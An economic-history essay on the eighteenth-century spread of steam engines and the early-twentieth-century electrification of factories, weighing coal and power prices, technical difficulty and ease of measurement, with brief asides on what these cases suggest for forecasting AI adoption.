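Engineers came to express fuel efficiency as "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot for each bushel of coal. *The Making of Steam Power Technology* reports that two Watt engines achieved duties of 22.2 and 20.5 million in a 1791 trial at the Wanlockhead lead mines. Improved Newcomen engines had a duty of about 10 million, so a Watt engine did the same pumping with roughly half the coal.

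Inventors also found ways to make engines turn machinery. James Pickard patented the use of a crank and flywheel in 1780, and Watt got around the patent with gears. In 1782 Watt patented an engine in which steam pushed the piston in both directions, which made the motion much more even. The separate condenser lowered the cost of work that engines already did, while rotary motion let them do work for which the older engine was unsuitable even with free coal.

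### Where people built the engines

The main evidence on location is a list of eighteenth-century British engines that John Kanefsky and John Robey compiled. *The early diffusion of the steam engine in Britain, 1700–1800* (Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann, 2011) uses an updated version with 2,279 engines and divides the century at the expiry of the Savery and Newcomen patent in 1733 and the arrival of Watt's engine in 1775.

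| Period | Newcomen engines built | Watt engines built |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1733 | 97 | – |
| 1734–1774 | 442 | – |
| 1775–1800 | 616 | 479 |

The Newcomen column includes a small number of Savery engines. The list records when people built engines but not how long they used them. It probably counts some engines twice because their owners moved them, and it misses small ones that left no records. Another historian put the number of Watt engines at 449.

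Nuvolari and colleagues classed coal as cheap in 33 counties and expensive in 51. At least ten Newcomen engines were built during the century in 18 of the cheap-coal counties, but in only three of the expensive-coal counties (Cornwall, Gloucester and London). A forecaster who knew only the price of coal would therefore have done well at predicting where Newcomen engines became common.

Other factors besides fuel also influenced the early pattern. Stafford and Warwick had far more engines than their share of British coal production would suggest, possibly because the busiest firm of engine builders was based there. The patent's owners charged up to £350 a year for a licence. Builders put up about four engines a year before the patent expired and about eleven a year over the next four decades, so the fee may have held adoption back even where coal was free.

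### How much difference did the price of coal make?

Nuvolari and colleagues then tested whether coal prices predicted the number of engines built in each county between 1775 and 1800. They ran separate regressions for Newcomen and Watt engines. Both controlled for the county's coal output, population, water wheels, blast furnaces, cotton mills, wool mills and patents for steam technology. Coal prices were available for only 41 counties, so to include all 84, they classified each county's coal as cheap or expensive instead of using its price.

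| Difference between otherwise similar counties | Newcomen engines | Watt engines |
|---|---|---|
| Coal costs one shilling more (41 counties) | 0.7 fewer | no significant difference |
| Coal is dear rather than cheap (84 counties) | 6.2 fewer | 3.6 fewer |
| One more steam patent (84 counties) | 0.4 more | no consistent difference |
| One more blast furnace (84 counties) | no significant difference | 0.35 more |

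Each extra shilling in the price of a ton of coal was associated with about 11 percent fewer Newcomen engines. The estimate for Watt engines was about 1 percent, which is smaller than its margin of error.

The figures of 6.2 and 3.6 exaggerate how much Newcomen and Watt engines differed in their sensitivity to coal prices, because people built more Newcomen engines overall. The model's coefficients imply that a county with expensive coal had about 86 percent fewer Newcomen engines and 74 percent fewer Watt engines than a similar county with cheap coal. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the gap between these percentages could be due to chance, and it almost disappears in a second version of the model.

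The two tests may disagree partly because they cover different places. Of the 43 counties without a recorded coal price, 35 are in the dear-coal group, including rural ones such as Rutland, Radnor and Caithness, where few people had a use for any steam engine. The regressions control for population and some industries, but they may still partly compare industrial with rural Britain. The line between cheap and dear coal is also rough, since the paper puts it at about 14 shillings a ton in one passage and 16 in another. The test with actual prices is therefore better evidence of how closely the spread of engines followed the price of coal, and in that test only Newcomen engines clearly followed it.

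The model leaves much of the variation unexplained, as some counties had many more engines than it predicts and others many fewer. Nuvolari and colleagues suggest that counties may have differed in their ability to absorb the new technology. The link between steam patents and Newcomen engines fits this, since local craftsmen usually built those engines, whereas Boulton and Watt sold theirs nationally. The researchers also couldn't measure the size of some industries that used a lot of steam power, such as brewing and waterworks.

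### Cheap fuel or flooded coal mines?

Coal mines had both cheap fuel and water to pump out, so engines could have clustered on coalfields for either reason. The regressions include coal output to separate the two. Among counties that mined the same amount of coal, those with cheaper coal still tended to have more Newcomen engines, which suggests that cheap fuel mattered in its own right. By the study's estimates, an extra million tons of coal a year was also associated with roughly twice as many engines of either type at a given coal price.

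This only partly separates the two explanations. Coal output doesn't measure how deep or wet the mines were, and a county's average price doesn't show what a colliery paid for its own refuse. The output and price figures also date from around 1800, after the engines had been pumping for years. Draining more mines presumably raised output and made coal cheaper, so the engines may have caused some of the low prices. A better test would count only engines used outside coal mines. Kanefsky and Robey recorded what each engine was for, but the regressions combine all uses.

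Evidence from smaller areas helps a little. Bogart, Bottomley and colleagues (2017), in *Transport networks and the adoption of steam engines in England and Wales*, matched 1,688 engines to parishes or towns. Only about 3 percent of parishes gained an engine between 1771 and 1800. Among parishes in the same county, having coal near the surface multiplied the odds of gaining one by about 12. Parishes with coal had both cheap fuel and mines that flooded, so this result can't separate the two effects. But being on the coast multiplied the odds by about 5, and each extra kilometre from a navigable river or canal lowered them by about 8 percent. Barges and ships were by far the cheapest way to move coal, so we'd expect this pattern if the cost of delivered fuel mattered. But they also carried everything else that industry bought and sold, so the pattern could have other causes. These results also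 come from a preliminary draft.

In the wool industry, manufacturers in the West Riding of Yorkshire, where coal was cheap, quickly adopted Newcomen engines to pump water over a wheel that drove carding and spinning machines. Manufacturers in Gloucester and Wiltshire, where coal was expensive, adopted steam very slowly. The two regions probably differed in other ways, but flooding can't explain this difference because the engines weren't draining mines.

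### Why did Cornwall buy engines when its coal was dear?

Cornish mines had to ship their coal from Swansea and pay duty on it. Yet the first Newcomen engine was probably at Wheal Vor, a Cornish tin mine, in 1710. A 1716 notice in the London Gazette, quoted by The Hopkin Thomas Project, listed engines at work in Stafford, Warwick, Cornwall and Flint. Coal was cheap in all of these except Cornwall. Other Cornish mines began to adopt engines only in the 1720s. By 1800 the county had built 75 Newcomen and 56 Watt engines, which put it among the leading users of both.

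The mines used engines despite expensive coal because keeping the old method also meant giving up the copper that miners couldn't reach. Copper mining was growing quickly, and the remaining ore lay deeper and deeper below the water. On the island of Anglesey, coal was also expensive, but copper lay near the surface and the mines didn't depend on steam engines to reach it. Miners there tripled their output between 1777 and 1786. Demand for engines therefore depended on the ore being under water as well as on the copper being valuable.

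The price of fuel still mattered in Cornwall. O'Sullivan (2021) reports in *Power & Profit* that the government agreed in 1741 to refund the duty on coal burned in engines at tin and copper mines. The number of engines then grew to about 60 by 1775. The refund doesn't explain all of this growth, because the patent had expired eight years before the refund and engine building was speeding up across Britain. Even with the refund, coal was so expensive that mines often lost money running the engines they already had.

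Demand for copper explains much of the timing after that. In 1779 the Navy ordered copper sheathing for the hulls of its whole fleet, and mine owners expected a boom. Cornish mines installed a cluster of Watt engines in the late 1770s and early 1780s. But copper sales were disappointing, and by March 1782 some of the most successful mines had shut down their engines. By April new Cornish orders had stopped. Orders resumed in 1784, after the outlook for copper improved. Watt's engine hadn't become less efficient in 1782, so fuel savings can't explain the pause. O'Sullivan concludes that adoption depended more on how much copper the owners expected to sell, and at what price, than on how much coal the engine saved.

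But high copper prices couldn't justify an inefficient engine at every depth. At the Poldice mine in 1785 and 1786, older engines would have needed three or four times as much coal as the newest Watt engine to raise the same water. O'Sullivan found from the mine's accounts that, with the older engines, it would have made enormous losses and closed. Some mines were worth draining even at the price of fuel for a Newcomen engine, but others could operate only because Watt's engine burned less coal.

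### Why a fuel-saving engine appeals where fuel is dear

Boulton and Watt made their money from a yearly charge, usually a third of the value of the coal that their engine saved compared with an older one. A mine that needed an engine anyway gained by choosing Watt's design when

$$\frac{2}{3}\,sP > E$$

Here $s$ is the amount of coal saved in a year, $P$ is the price of coal, and $E$ is any extra yearly cost of building and maintaining the more complicated engine. The left side grows with $P$, so high coal prices favor the efficient engine over the wasteful one.

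The partners' estimate for the Chasewater mine in 1777 shows how much this mattered. They expected their engine to burn 2.5 weys of coal a day (a wey was an old measure of volume), while two older engines would have burned 6.5. At about £2.58 a wey and 300 working days a year, the new engine would save £3,090 a year. The mine would keep £2,060 of that and pay the partners £1,030. If coal had cost a fifth as much, the mine would have kept only £412, and the partners would have had less reason to seek its business. In 1783 Boulton called Cornwall "the only spot to anchor our business".

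Expensive coal therefore discouraged people from using steam at all, but encouraged those who did use it to buy the more efficient Watt type. If the two effects were of similar size, the number of Watt engines would show little relation to the price of coal, which matches the result of the regression on actual prices. The counts for the largest users show the same pattern. The last column gives Watt engines as a share of all engines of the two types.

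| County | Coal | Newcomen, 1700–1800 | Watt, 1775–1800 | Watt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northumberland | cheap | 163 | 20 | 11% |
| Durham | cheap | 103 | 18 | 15% |
| West Riding | cheap | 100 | 22 | 18% |
| Shropshire | cheap | 74 | 44 | 37% |
| Lancashire | cheap | 85 | 74 | 47% |
| Cornwall | dear | 75 | 56 | 43% |
| London | dear | 44 | 77 | 64% |

Cornwall and London together built about 10 percent of Britain's Newcomen engines but 28 percent of its Watt engines. In the northeastern coalfield, where fuel savings were worth little, owners mostly kept to Newcomen's design. Fuel costs alone don't explain the pattern in Lancashire, where coal was cheap but cotton mills needed steady rotary motion, which Watt's engine supplied better.

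This means that anyone applying the cheap-input hypothesis to AI has to specify which version of the technology they mean. A more economical AI system may spread first among people who found the earlier one too expensive, while those with cheap computing or plentiful data keep using what they have.

### Did measurement come before adoption?

Steam power provides little evidence on the easy-verification hypothesis, which predicts that a technology spreads first to work that is easy to check. Its early and late uses didn't clearly differ in how easily people could check the result. A mine owner could check an engine's basic output without instruments by seeing whether the workings were dry, and this may have helped the first sales. But a manufacturer could inspect yarn too, so easy checking doesn't explain why engines drained mines decades before they drove spinning machines. The main obstacles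 in mills were the engines' uneven motion and the cost of coal.

Efficiency was harder to judge than output, and for a long time people bought engines without a standard way to measure it. About 540 Newcomen engines were built before Watt's went on sale. William Pole's 1844 book *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* reprints an agreement that Boulton, Watt and several other men signed about a new engine. It set the coal consumption of the two engines already at the mine at 14,080 bushels over 61 days, at a given pumping speed. The saving would be the difference between that figure and what the new engine burned. Pole adds that engineers at the time didn't yet usually calculate duty, the work an engine did per bushel of coal.

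Watt's engine was measured as it was adopted. Watt introduced a stroke counter in 1775. At Chasewater the partners expected 100 gallons a stroke and 12 strokes a minute, or 1,728,000 gallons a day. Cornish mines already measured the coal they burned, because customs officers required it before refunding the duty. This tax rule happened to make the new engine easier to check, because Boulton and Watt could combine the stroke and coal records into monthly tables of how much coal it had saved.

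These records didn't prevent disputes, because payment depended on savings and nobody could measure how much coal an older engine would have burned. O'Sullivan found that the engine at Poldice was compared with one that didn't exist and that the mine couldn't have afforded to run. If such an engine would have burned four times as much coal, the "saving" was three times the mine's actual coal bill, and the partners' third was as large as the whole bill. Mine owners accused the partners of cheating. Boulton reported being told that only one man in the county understood the tables, and at least one owner signed them without understanding them. At Poldice the partners eventually accepted a fixed annual payment.

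Measurement may have helped more in manufacturing. Watt's firm established horsepower as a standard unit, and mill owners adopted the rule of thumb that one horsepower would drive 100 cotton spindles. An owner planning a mill with 2,000 spindles could then estimate that it needed about 20 horsepower and compare the cost of steam and water before buying anything. Nuvolari and colleagues suggest this was perhaps one of the main reasons manufacturers took up the engine. They didn't test this, and it would be hard to test because the new unit arrived at about the same time as rotary motion and Boulton's energetic marketing.

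Other ways of checking engines came too late to explain early adoption. An assistant of Watt's developed the indicator, which drew a diagram of the pressure inside the cylinder, in 1796. Watt's firm kept it secret until about 1826, so rival builders and their customers couldn't use it to compare engines. Lean's Engine Reporter, which regularly published the performance of Cornish engines, dates from the early nineteenth century, when Cornwall had already built more than 130 engines. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* connects these reports with the development of high-pressure engines. The reports may have helped engineers improve the technology, but they can't have persuaded Cornish mines to adopt it, because the mines were already using it.

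### From mines to ironworks and mills

Ironworks were the next important users. From the 1740s, ironmasters in Shropshire used Newcomen engines during droughts to keep water flowing to the wheels that blew air into their furnaces. Coal was cheap there, and the engine still only had to pump water. Textile mills followed in larger numbers from the 1780s. *The Steam Revolution* (2021) attributes the engine's move from rural mines into towns and factories to Watt's fuel efficiency, the new rotary engines and rapid growth in demand for power, mainly from cotton.

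Steam power's first niche, draining coal mines, was a better guide to its second use than to its third. Someone who had seen engines there could have guessed that they would soon pump water at ironworks on the same coalfields. Their spread to cotton mills was harder to predict. Cheap coal in Lancashire favoured it, but the mills needed engines that produced a different kind of motion, and ranking places by fuel price would not have shown when inventors would manage that.

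As engines improved, the price of coal had less influence on where they could pay. Let $f$ be the coal an engine burns for a given amount of work. The difference in fuel cost between a dear place and a cheap one is

$$f\,(P_{\text{dear}} - P_{\text{cheap}})$$

so it shrinks in proportion to $f$ even if coal prices stay the same. Allen reports that pumping engines burned 44 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour in 1727 and only 3 pounds in 1847. A ten-horsepower engine running day and night would have needed about 4.7 tons a day at the first rate and a third of a ton at the second. If coal cost ten shillings a ton more in one county than in another, the engine there would have cost 47 shillings a day more to run in 1727, but only about 3 shillings more in 1847. Allen concludes that by then the price of coal was irrelevant to whether an engine was worth using.

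The change was already visible in where engines were installed before 1800. Counties with many Newcomen engines tended to border one another in all three periods, but Watt engines showed no significant clustering. Some went to the southeast of England, which had almost no Newcomen engines. Nuvolari and colleagues point out that better fuel economy is only one possible reason. Boulton and Watt aimed at the whole country from the start, and sent distant customers booklets on how to put up and run an engine. Local craftsmen built most Newcomen engines, so these engines may have stayed near the coalfields partly because the people who knew how to build them stayed there.

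Steam also competed with water power. According to *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power*, water remained cheaper throughout the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but by the 1840s the best engines had made the difference trivial. Steam then overtook water because growing industries needed power in places without a suitable river, which mattered more than the small remaining difference in running costs.

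By 1870 mines were no longer the main users of steam power. Kanefsky estimated that manufacturing had about two thirds of Britain's stationary steam power that year and mining just over a quarter. Bottomley, who reproduces these figures, argues that even they miss many engines in manufacturing. His evidence comes from Suffolk, a farming county with expensive coal and no mines, where no engines were built in the eighteenth century. He listed the engines built there between 1800 and 1870 and found far more steam power than earlier estimates allowed for. Some of Suffolk's industries used steam, even when they needed only a little power, because neither wind nor water could do the job.

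## Did electricity spread first where power was cheap?

Industries that needed a lot of power used more electricity when they were near a hydroelectric plant, where electricity was cheap. But several of the first industries to buy electric motors needed little power. The price of power therefore helps explain where factories electrified, but it explains less about which kinds of work they electrified first.

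### From electric light to a motor on each machine

Thomas Edison began selling electricity in 1882, mainly for lighting. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates its first use for driving factory machinery to about 1883. Motors then usually had less than one horsepower, so they could drive only small machines. Frank Sprague, a former employee of Edison, introduced reliable motors of more than one horsepower in 1885, and by late 1886 American customers were using 250 of them.

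Sprague designed these motors to run on Edison's lighting circuits. Edison's company encouraged people to buy them because most customers used their lamps at night, and its generators could supply motors during the day at little extra cost. Demand for light had already justified building the generators and wires, so the power early motor users got was partly a by-product of lighting.

A typical factory still got its power from one steam engine or water wheel, which turned a long shaft hung from the ceiling. Belts carried the motion from this "line shaft" to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when most machines were idle, and turning them used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or the line shaft broke, a whole room or even the whole factory stopped.

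Factories replaced this system in three overlapping stages:

1. A large motor took the place of the steam engine and turned the same shafts. In a textile mill, one motor might drive more than a thousand looms.
2. From the early 1890s, some factories used "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. They could then stop one department while the others kept working.
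3. In "unit drive", each machine had its own motor. A few manufacturers tried this before 1900, but it became the most common arrangement only in the late 1910s and 1920s.

Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. Unit drive saved more energy but often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to meet the peak demand of its own machine. Its main advantage was that owners no longer had to line machines up under a shaft, so they could arrange them in the order of the work and run cranes overhead where belts had been in the way.

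Devine's figures, which come from the manufacturing census, show how quickly motors replaced other ways of driving machinery in American factories.

| Year | Electric share of the power driving machinery |
|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

### Which work did motors take over first?

Printing adopted electric motors far ahead of other manufacturing. In 1889 American manufacturers had just over 15,000 horsepower of electric motors, about 0.25% of the power that drove their machinery. Printers and publishers owned more than a quarter of those motors. By 1900 printing got most of its power from electricity, according to Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*. They suggest that the Government Printing Office's successful switch to electric power in 1895 may have encouraged other printers.

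Street railways switched even faster. Several cities had tried electric streetcars by the mid-1880s, but American Heritage describes the early systems as unreliable and possibly uneconomic. In 1887 Sprague agreed to build a 12-mile railway with 40 electric cars in Richmond, Virginia, and it opened the next year. History of Railroad's *First large-scale electric trolley line in the world* reports that companies had built or ordered 110 electric railways with Sprague's equipment within two years of the opening. By 1917 the industry had about 44,000 miles of track, according to IEEE Cincinnati's *Scanning the Past*.

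Cotton mills followed more slowly. An early all-electric mill opened in Columbia, South Carolina, in 1894, near a river whose bank was too steep for the mill to use water power mechanically. General Electric offered to deliver the river's power as electricity and drive groups of machines with seventeen 65-horsepower motors. The company had reportedly never built anything of the kind even a sixth as powerful, and its bid was the most expensive, but the owners accepted it. Yet Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, found that only 5 percent of cotton mills in neighbouring North Carolina used electricity in 1905, rising to 83 percent by 1926.

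Paper machines came later still. A paper machine forms, presses and dries a continuous sheet in a series of sections, and the sheet can tear if their speeds don't match closely. In the older arrangement, one engine or motor drove all the sections through shafts and belts. Staege (1926), in *Electrification of Paper-Making Machines*, reported that machines had become too fast for mechanical drive and needed a separate motor for each section. Norris (1926), in *Sectional electric drive for paper machines*, wrote that one such system had been in use for some time in Europe and Canada but had only recently reached the United States. Both engineers worked for companies in the business, so they had a reason to stress the need for separate motors. Paper mills may have used motors much earlier for simpler jobs, such as pumping.

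| Use | Early example | Later spread |
|---|---|---|
| Street railways | Richmond, 1888 | 110 systems within two years, counting those on order |
| Printing | many shops by 1889 | most of the industry's power by 1900 |
| Cotton mills | Columbia, South Carolina, 1894 | 5% of North Carolina mills in 1905, 83% in 1926 |
| Paper machines with a motor for each section | Europe and Canada, before 1926 | one system still new to the United States in 1926 |

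The rows measure different things, so they give only a rough order. In *Diffusion of general-purpose technologies*, Goldfarb (2005) offers an explanation for why electricity spread sooner in some applications than in others. He compared adoption in urban transit, printing and paper making between 1880 and 1930, before and after engineers found workable electric solutions to particular problems in each. Long delays reflected how hard it was to make electricity work in a given application, and adoption was generally fast once a solution existed.

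Street railways fit this account well, but the argument depends on when a workable solution is judged to have appeared. Electric streetcars ran before 1888, and people now regard Richmond as the breakthrough partly because so many cities copied it. If a solution counts as workable only once people rush to buy it, fast adoption follows by definition. A forecaster using Goldfarb's idea would have to judge the technical difficulty of each application before seeing who adopts it.

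### Why small users of power could come first

Cheap power might also explain why printers adopted electricity early, if "cheap" means cheaper than the alternative. The engineer Louis Bell told the Franklin Institute in 1891 that electricity usually cost less than steam for people who needed only a little power, but large factories did better with their own steam engines. Small engines wasted much more fuel than large ones, while a central station could generate electricity in bulk and sell it in small amounts.

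A simplified version of this comparison treats a steam engine as having a fixed yearly cost $F$, plus a cost $s$ for each horsepower the factory uses. Electricity has no fixed cost but a higher cost $e$ per horsepower. A factory that needs $h$ horsepower then saves money with electricity if

$$h < \frac{F}{e - s}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that an engine costs 300 dollars a year plus 20 dollars per horsepower, and electricity costs 80 dollars per horsepower. Electricity is cheaper for anyone who needs less than 5 horsepower. If its price falls to 30 dollars near a waterfall, it is cheaper there for anyone who needs less than 30 horsepower, and if it falls to 20 dollars, electricity is cheaper for everyone.

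At any given price, then, small users switch before large ones, and a lower price brings in larger users. This could be part of the reason a print shop in a city with no cheap water power bought a motor before a flour mill did. Devine reports that printing, clothing and textile firms also valued cleanliness, steady speed and easy control.

Cheap power played a larger role among factories that generated their own electricity. In 1899, 85 percent of their generating capacity was hydroelectric, and less than 10 percent used steam engines. These factories clearly began where falling water was available. But by 1909 their hydroelectric capacity had grown only about two and a half times, while steam had grown to 71 percent of the total. Most of the growth therefore came from factories that had to burn fuel, and an 1899 forecast based only on where falling water was available would have missed it.

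### Did nearness to hydroelectric plants matter?

Fiszbein and colleagues tested the effect of cheap power more carefully. They used census figures from 1890 to 1940 for 142 industries in 134 mostly urban areas, which together accounted for between a third and a half of American manufacturing. They measured an industry's need for power by the horsepower it used per unit of output in 1890, before many factories had electric motors. They counted a county as having access to cheap electricity if there was a large hydroelectric plant within 70 kilometres in 1912. These plants generated electricity much more cheaply than most others, and it was still too expensive to send far.

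Counties near these plants may have had other advantages, such as rivers for transport. To get around this, Fiszbein and colleagues looked at gaps between industries. Flour mills were among the heaviest users of power in 1890 and makers of fur goods among the lightest. If cheap power mattered, flour mills should have pulled further ahead of furriers in counties near a plant than in other counties. A river that helped both industries equally would make no difference to the gap. Their equation for growth since 1890 is

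$$\Delta \log y_{ict} = \gamma_t\,(H_i \times P_c) + \theta_{it} + \theta_{ct} + \varepsilon_{ict}$$

Here $y$ is an outcome such as output per worker, for industry $i$ in county $c$ and year $t$. $H_i$ is the industry's need for power in 1890, and $P_c$ is 1 if the county was near a plant and 0 otherwise. The two $\theta$ terms remove whatever affected an industry everywhere or a county as a whole, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder. The number of interest is $\gamma_t$, the extra growth of power-intensive industries near a plant.

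The local data on electricity use cover only 1920. Fiszbein and colleagues compared an industry at the 75th percentile of power needs with one at the 25th. By 1920, the gap in electricity use between two such industries had grown about 10 percent more near a hydroelectric plant than elsewhere. The effect was statistically significant for electric horsepower per worker but not for electric horsepower per unit of output.

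Cheap power is a plausible reason electricity spread first where it did, but the price data are not ideal. In 1947, 27 years after electricity use was measured, manufacturers within 70 kilometres of one of the early plants paid about one cent less per kilowatt-hour, roughly half the average price. Household prices from around 1920 were clearly lower only in counties that already had a plant in 1900. Fiszbein and colleagues chose 70 kilometres because the differences in price and electricity use faded at about that distance, so the fading isn't separate evidence for their explanation. When they used distance instead of a cut-off, the link with electricity use was weaker.

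The main difficulty in telling which industries adopted electricity first is that 1920 is late. By then, electric motors already supplied more than half of factory power, and an industry that used a lot of electricity could have started in 1895 or 1915.

National figures go back further, and they show that industries that needed more power in 1890 had increased their use of electricity more by 1900. Their lead grew until 1930. But the few industries that had begun to use electricity by 1890 generally ended up using less of it. If electricity's share of an industry's power in 1890 was 10 percent higher than another industry's, its electric horsepower per worker in 1920 was about 8 percent lower on average.

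Ranking industries in 1890 by how much they already used electric motors would have put the eventual heavy users in roughly reverse order. Ranking them by their need for power would have predicted heavy use better but missed printing's early lead. Forecasters of AI agents likewise need to specify whether they are predicting who will delegate work first or who will eventually delegate the most.

Differences between countries also fit the idea that cheap power mattered. Ristuccia and Solomou found in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* that American factories used about three times as much electricity per worker as European ones for most of the period before the Second World War. In 1935 British manufacturers paid about 1.65 US cents per kilowatt-hour, about 50 percent more than American manufacturers did. But American labour was also expensive. Relative to the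 price of electricity, wages were at least twice as high in the United States as in Britain, France, Germany or Japan. American factories therefore had two reasons to use more electricity, and a comparison of five countries can't show how much each one mattered.

### Why did many factories wait?

Damron's study compares factories within North Carolina, and cotton mills with each other, using reports that factories made to the state between 1905 and 1926. The reports include 714 cotton mills. When a mill electrified, its output per worker rose by about 10 percent compared with mills that didn't. Output rose by about 9 percent after allowing for changes in the number of workers, spindles and horsepower. Because Damron followed the same mills over time, lasting differences such as a good location can't explain these gains. But if a mill hired a better manager in the same year as it bought motors,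 that could still distort the estimates.

Many mills waited despite these gains, partly because some already had cheap power. Mills that ran only on steam were about 8 percentage points more likely to electrify by the next report than mills that ran only on water. A water wheel costs little to run once built, so the cost of the present method in the adoption condition was low, and the owner had less to save by switching. A river could therefore speed up electrification by supplying a hydroelectric plant, or slow it down by turning a mill's wheel directly.

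Damron also found that, among North Carolina factories outside textiles and furniture, those within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away, but those 30 to 70 kilometres away were not. This is a shorter range than Fiszbein and colleagues found for the country as a whole, perhaps because Damron looked at whether factories used any electricity, while Fiszbein and colleagues measured how much was used. Damron's comparison doesn't account for general differences between counties, so towns near the plants may have had other advantages.

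Many owners also had trouble paying for the change. In 1915, corporate-owned factories were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than those with a single owner. Most of this gap came from differences between industries. Within the same industry it was 9 points, and among factories with similar amounts of capital it was only 3. Larger cotton mills also electrified sooner, probably because they could spread the set-up cost over more output. Bell's 1891 comparison would suggest the opposite. By the time most cotton mills were deciding whether to electrify, the cost of conversion seems to have mattered more than the inefficiency of small steam engines.

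Old equipment was another obstacle. After 1915 new cotton mills overwhelmingly started with electricity, while many older ones kept their steam engines and water wheels. Of the 136 mills that entered the industry after 1919, only 19 didn't use electricity. Three of those had bought an existing factory, and five were in towns with no other electrified mill.

This pattern supports the economist Paul David's argument that replacing a steam engine with an electric motor brought only some of the benefit of electricity. The rest required a new layout, and often a new building, so owners had good reason to wait until their old plant wore out. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) uses this argument to explain the jump in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War, when factories designed around electric power became common.

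Devine's evidence is consistent with this. In 1901 toolmakers still built most machines for belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their models to unit drive. Few manufacturers would scrap a working power system early. Some suppliers tried to make the change easier. From 1905, for example, the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation work for free.

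The North Carolina mills give some direct evidence that partial change brought little gain. Compared with mills that had no electricity, mills that used only electricity produced about 10 percent more per worker, while mills that combined it with steam or water power produced hardly any more. But this comparison doesn't follow mills over time, and the partly electrified ones were much bigger, so other differences may have contributed to the gap.

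### Price, technical difficulty or old factories?

Researchers disagree about what held factories back once motors were available. David emphasised how long it took to redesign factories. Goldfarb rejects the view that costly adaptation by users usually explains delay. Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that the main barrier was that electricity was expensive or unavailable in many places, and that factories reorganised quickly once they could get it cheaply.

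Fiszbein and colleagues reason that slow redesign should have delayed the benefits near hydroelectric plants as much as anywhere else. But compared with the same industries elsewhere, output per worker near a plant had grown 4 percent more by 1900 in an industry that needed a lot of power than in one that needed little, and about 11 percent more by 1920. The high-need industries near plants also employed people in a wider range of occupations by 1910, which suggests that they had reorganised work. A nationwide comparison of industries shows no clear benefit before 1930. Fiszbein and colleagues think earlier researchers saw a long delay because they relied on such national figures.

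The estimate for 1920 is fairly secure, but the one for 1900 isn't. The margins of error for both 1900 and 1910 include zero once the analysis allows for how productive each industry already was in 1890. A benefit by 1900 would also be surprising because motors then supplied less than 5 percent of factory power. If the benefits became substantial only by 1920, owners may have had two decades to redesign the factories near the plants. The evidence that cheap power brought the benefits sooner is therefore better than the evidence that redesign was quick.

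Cheaper energy can't directly explain why electrification raised productivity so much. Fiszbein and colleagues calculate that 1 percent more electric horsepower per dollar of value added led to 1.5 percent more output per worker. But Devine found that fuel or purchased electricity usually accounted for between 0.5 and 3 percent of production costs. Even at the top of that range, cutting the power bill by a quarter would have reduced total costs by less than 1 percent. Either reorganisation produced most of the gain, or being near a power plant helped power-intensive industries in some other way.

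Managers at the time also played down the price of power. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said the company would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts. But he had already made the change and was pleased with it, and owners who rejected motors because of the price were less likely to give talks about their decision.

The best evidence that existing equipment mattered comes from comparing new and old cotton mills. They made similar products and could buy the same motors, so technical difficulty can't explain why new mills chose electricity while old ones kept steam. Price can't easily explain it either, unless new mills chose sites closer to power lines, as some probably did. In 1929 North Carolina's cotton mills bought 77 percent of their power as electricity, compared with 41 percent in Massachusetts, where the industry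 was older. But North Carolina was also expanding its hydroelectric supply, so the age of the mills may not explain the whole difference.

The 10 percent gain is an average for mills that electrified, and those with the most to gain probably went first. A mill with a good water wheel, no power line and little access to credit might have gained much less, so owners who waited weren't necessarily making a mistake.

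Technical difficulty explains differences between applications better than the price of power does. However cheap electricity was, a fast paper machine couldn't run on separate motors until engineers could keep their speeds matched. Paper goods were among the most power-intensive products in 1890, so a ranking by need for power would have placed them near the front. But adoption wasn't always fast once a solution existed. The Columbia mill showed in 1894 that large motors could run a textile factory, yet eleven years later 95 percent of North Carolina's cotton mills still didn't use electricity.

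The disagreement is also narrower than it first appears because, as Fiszbein and colleagues note, David and Wright themselves blamed Britain's slower productivity growth in the 1920s on a lack of cheap purchased electricity in its industrial districts. High prices and the need to redesign factories can both cause delay, since an owner has little reason to redesign a factory around electricity until it is available at a good price.

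### Did easy checking play any part?

The evidence on this is limited. None of these studies rated industries by how easily people could check the results of electrification, or linked electricity metering to the order in which industries adopted electricity.

The best clue comes from an engineer at the Crocker-Wheeler Electric Company, who recalled in 1901 that many factories had introduced electric power because the company promised to cut their coal bills by 20 to 60 percent. An owner could check that promise by comparing one year's bills with the next. Customers noticed other, more important savings only afterwards. Manufacturers reported that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. If this account is right, a small benefit that was easy to measure helped persuade people to try the technology before they knew about a larger one. Sprague similarly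 compared the costs of horses and electric traction in June 1888, soon after the Richmond railway opened (*Sprague on an Electrical Revolution in Urban Transportation*). But owners in any industry could compare coal bills, so this doesn't explain why printers adopted electric power before paper makers.

Printers may have adopted electric motors early because the motors ran at a steadier speed. Belts slipped when the load changed, which altered the machine's speed and could spoil the work. A motor on each press held a more even speed, and a printer could judge the result by looking at the page. We can't tell from this whether printers bought motors because the improvement was easy to see or because it was worth a lot to them.

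Electrified cotton mills showed little sign of making better goods. Damron compared the value of each mill's output with the weight of cotton it used, since finer goods sell for more per pound. Electrified mills produced slightly more value per pound of cotton, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Paper making is a counterexample to the simple rule that electric drive spread first where its results were easy to see. A torn sheet is at least as obvious as a badly printed page, yet some American mills were only beginning to put separate motors on their paper machines in the 1920s.

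## Did computers and software take over first the work that was easiest to check?

Computers first took over work whose rules people could write down, and some of that work was hard to check. Computing is a better test of the easy-verification hypothesis than steam or electric power, because payroll errors can go unnoticed, while anyone can see that a loom has stopped.

### From shell trajectories to spreadsheets

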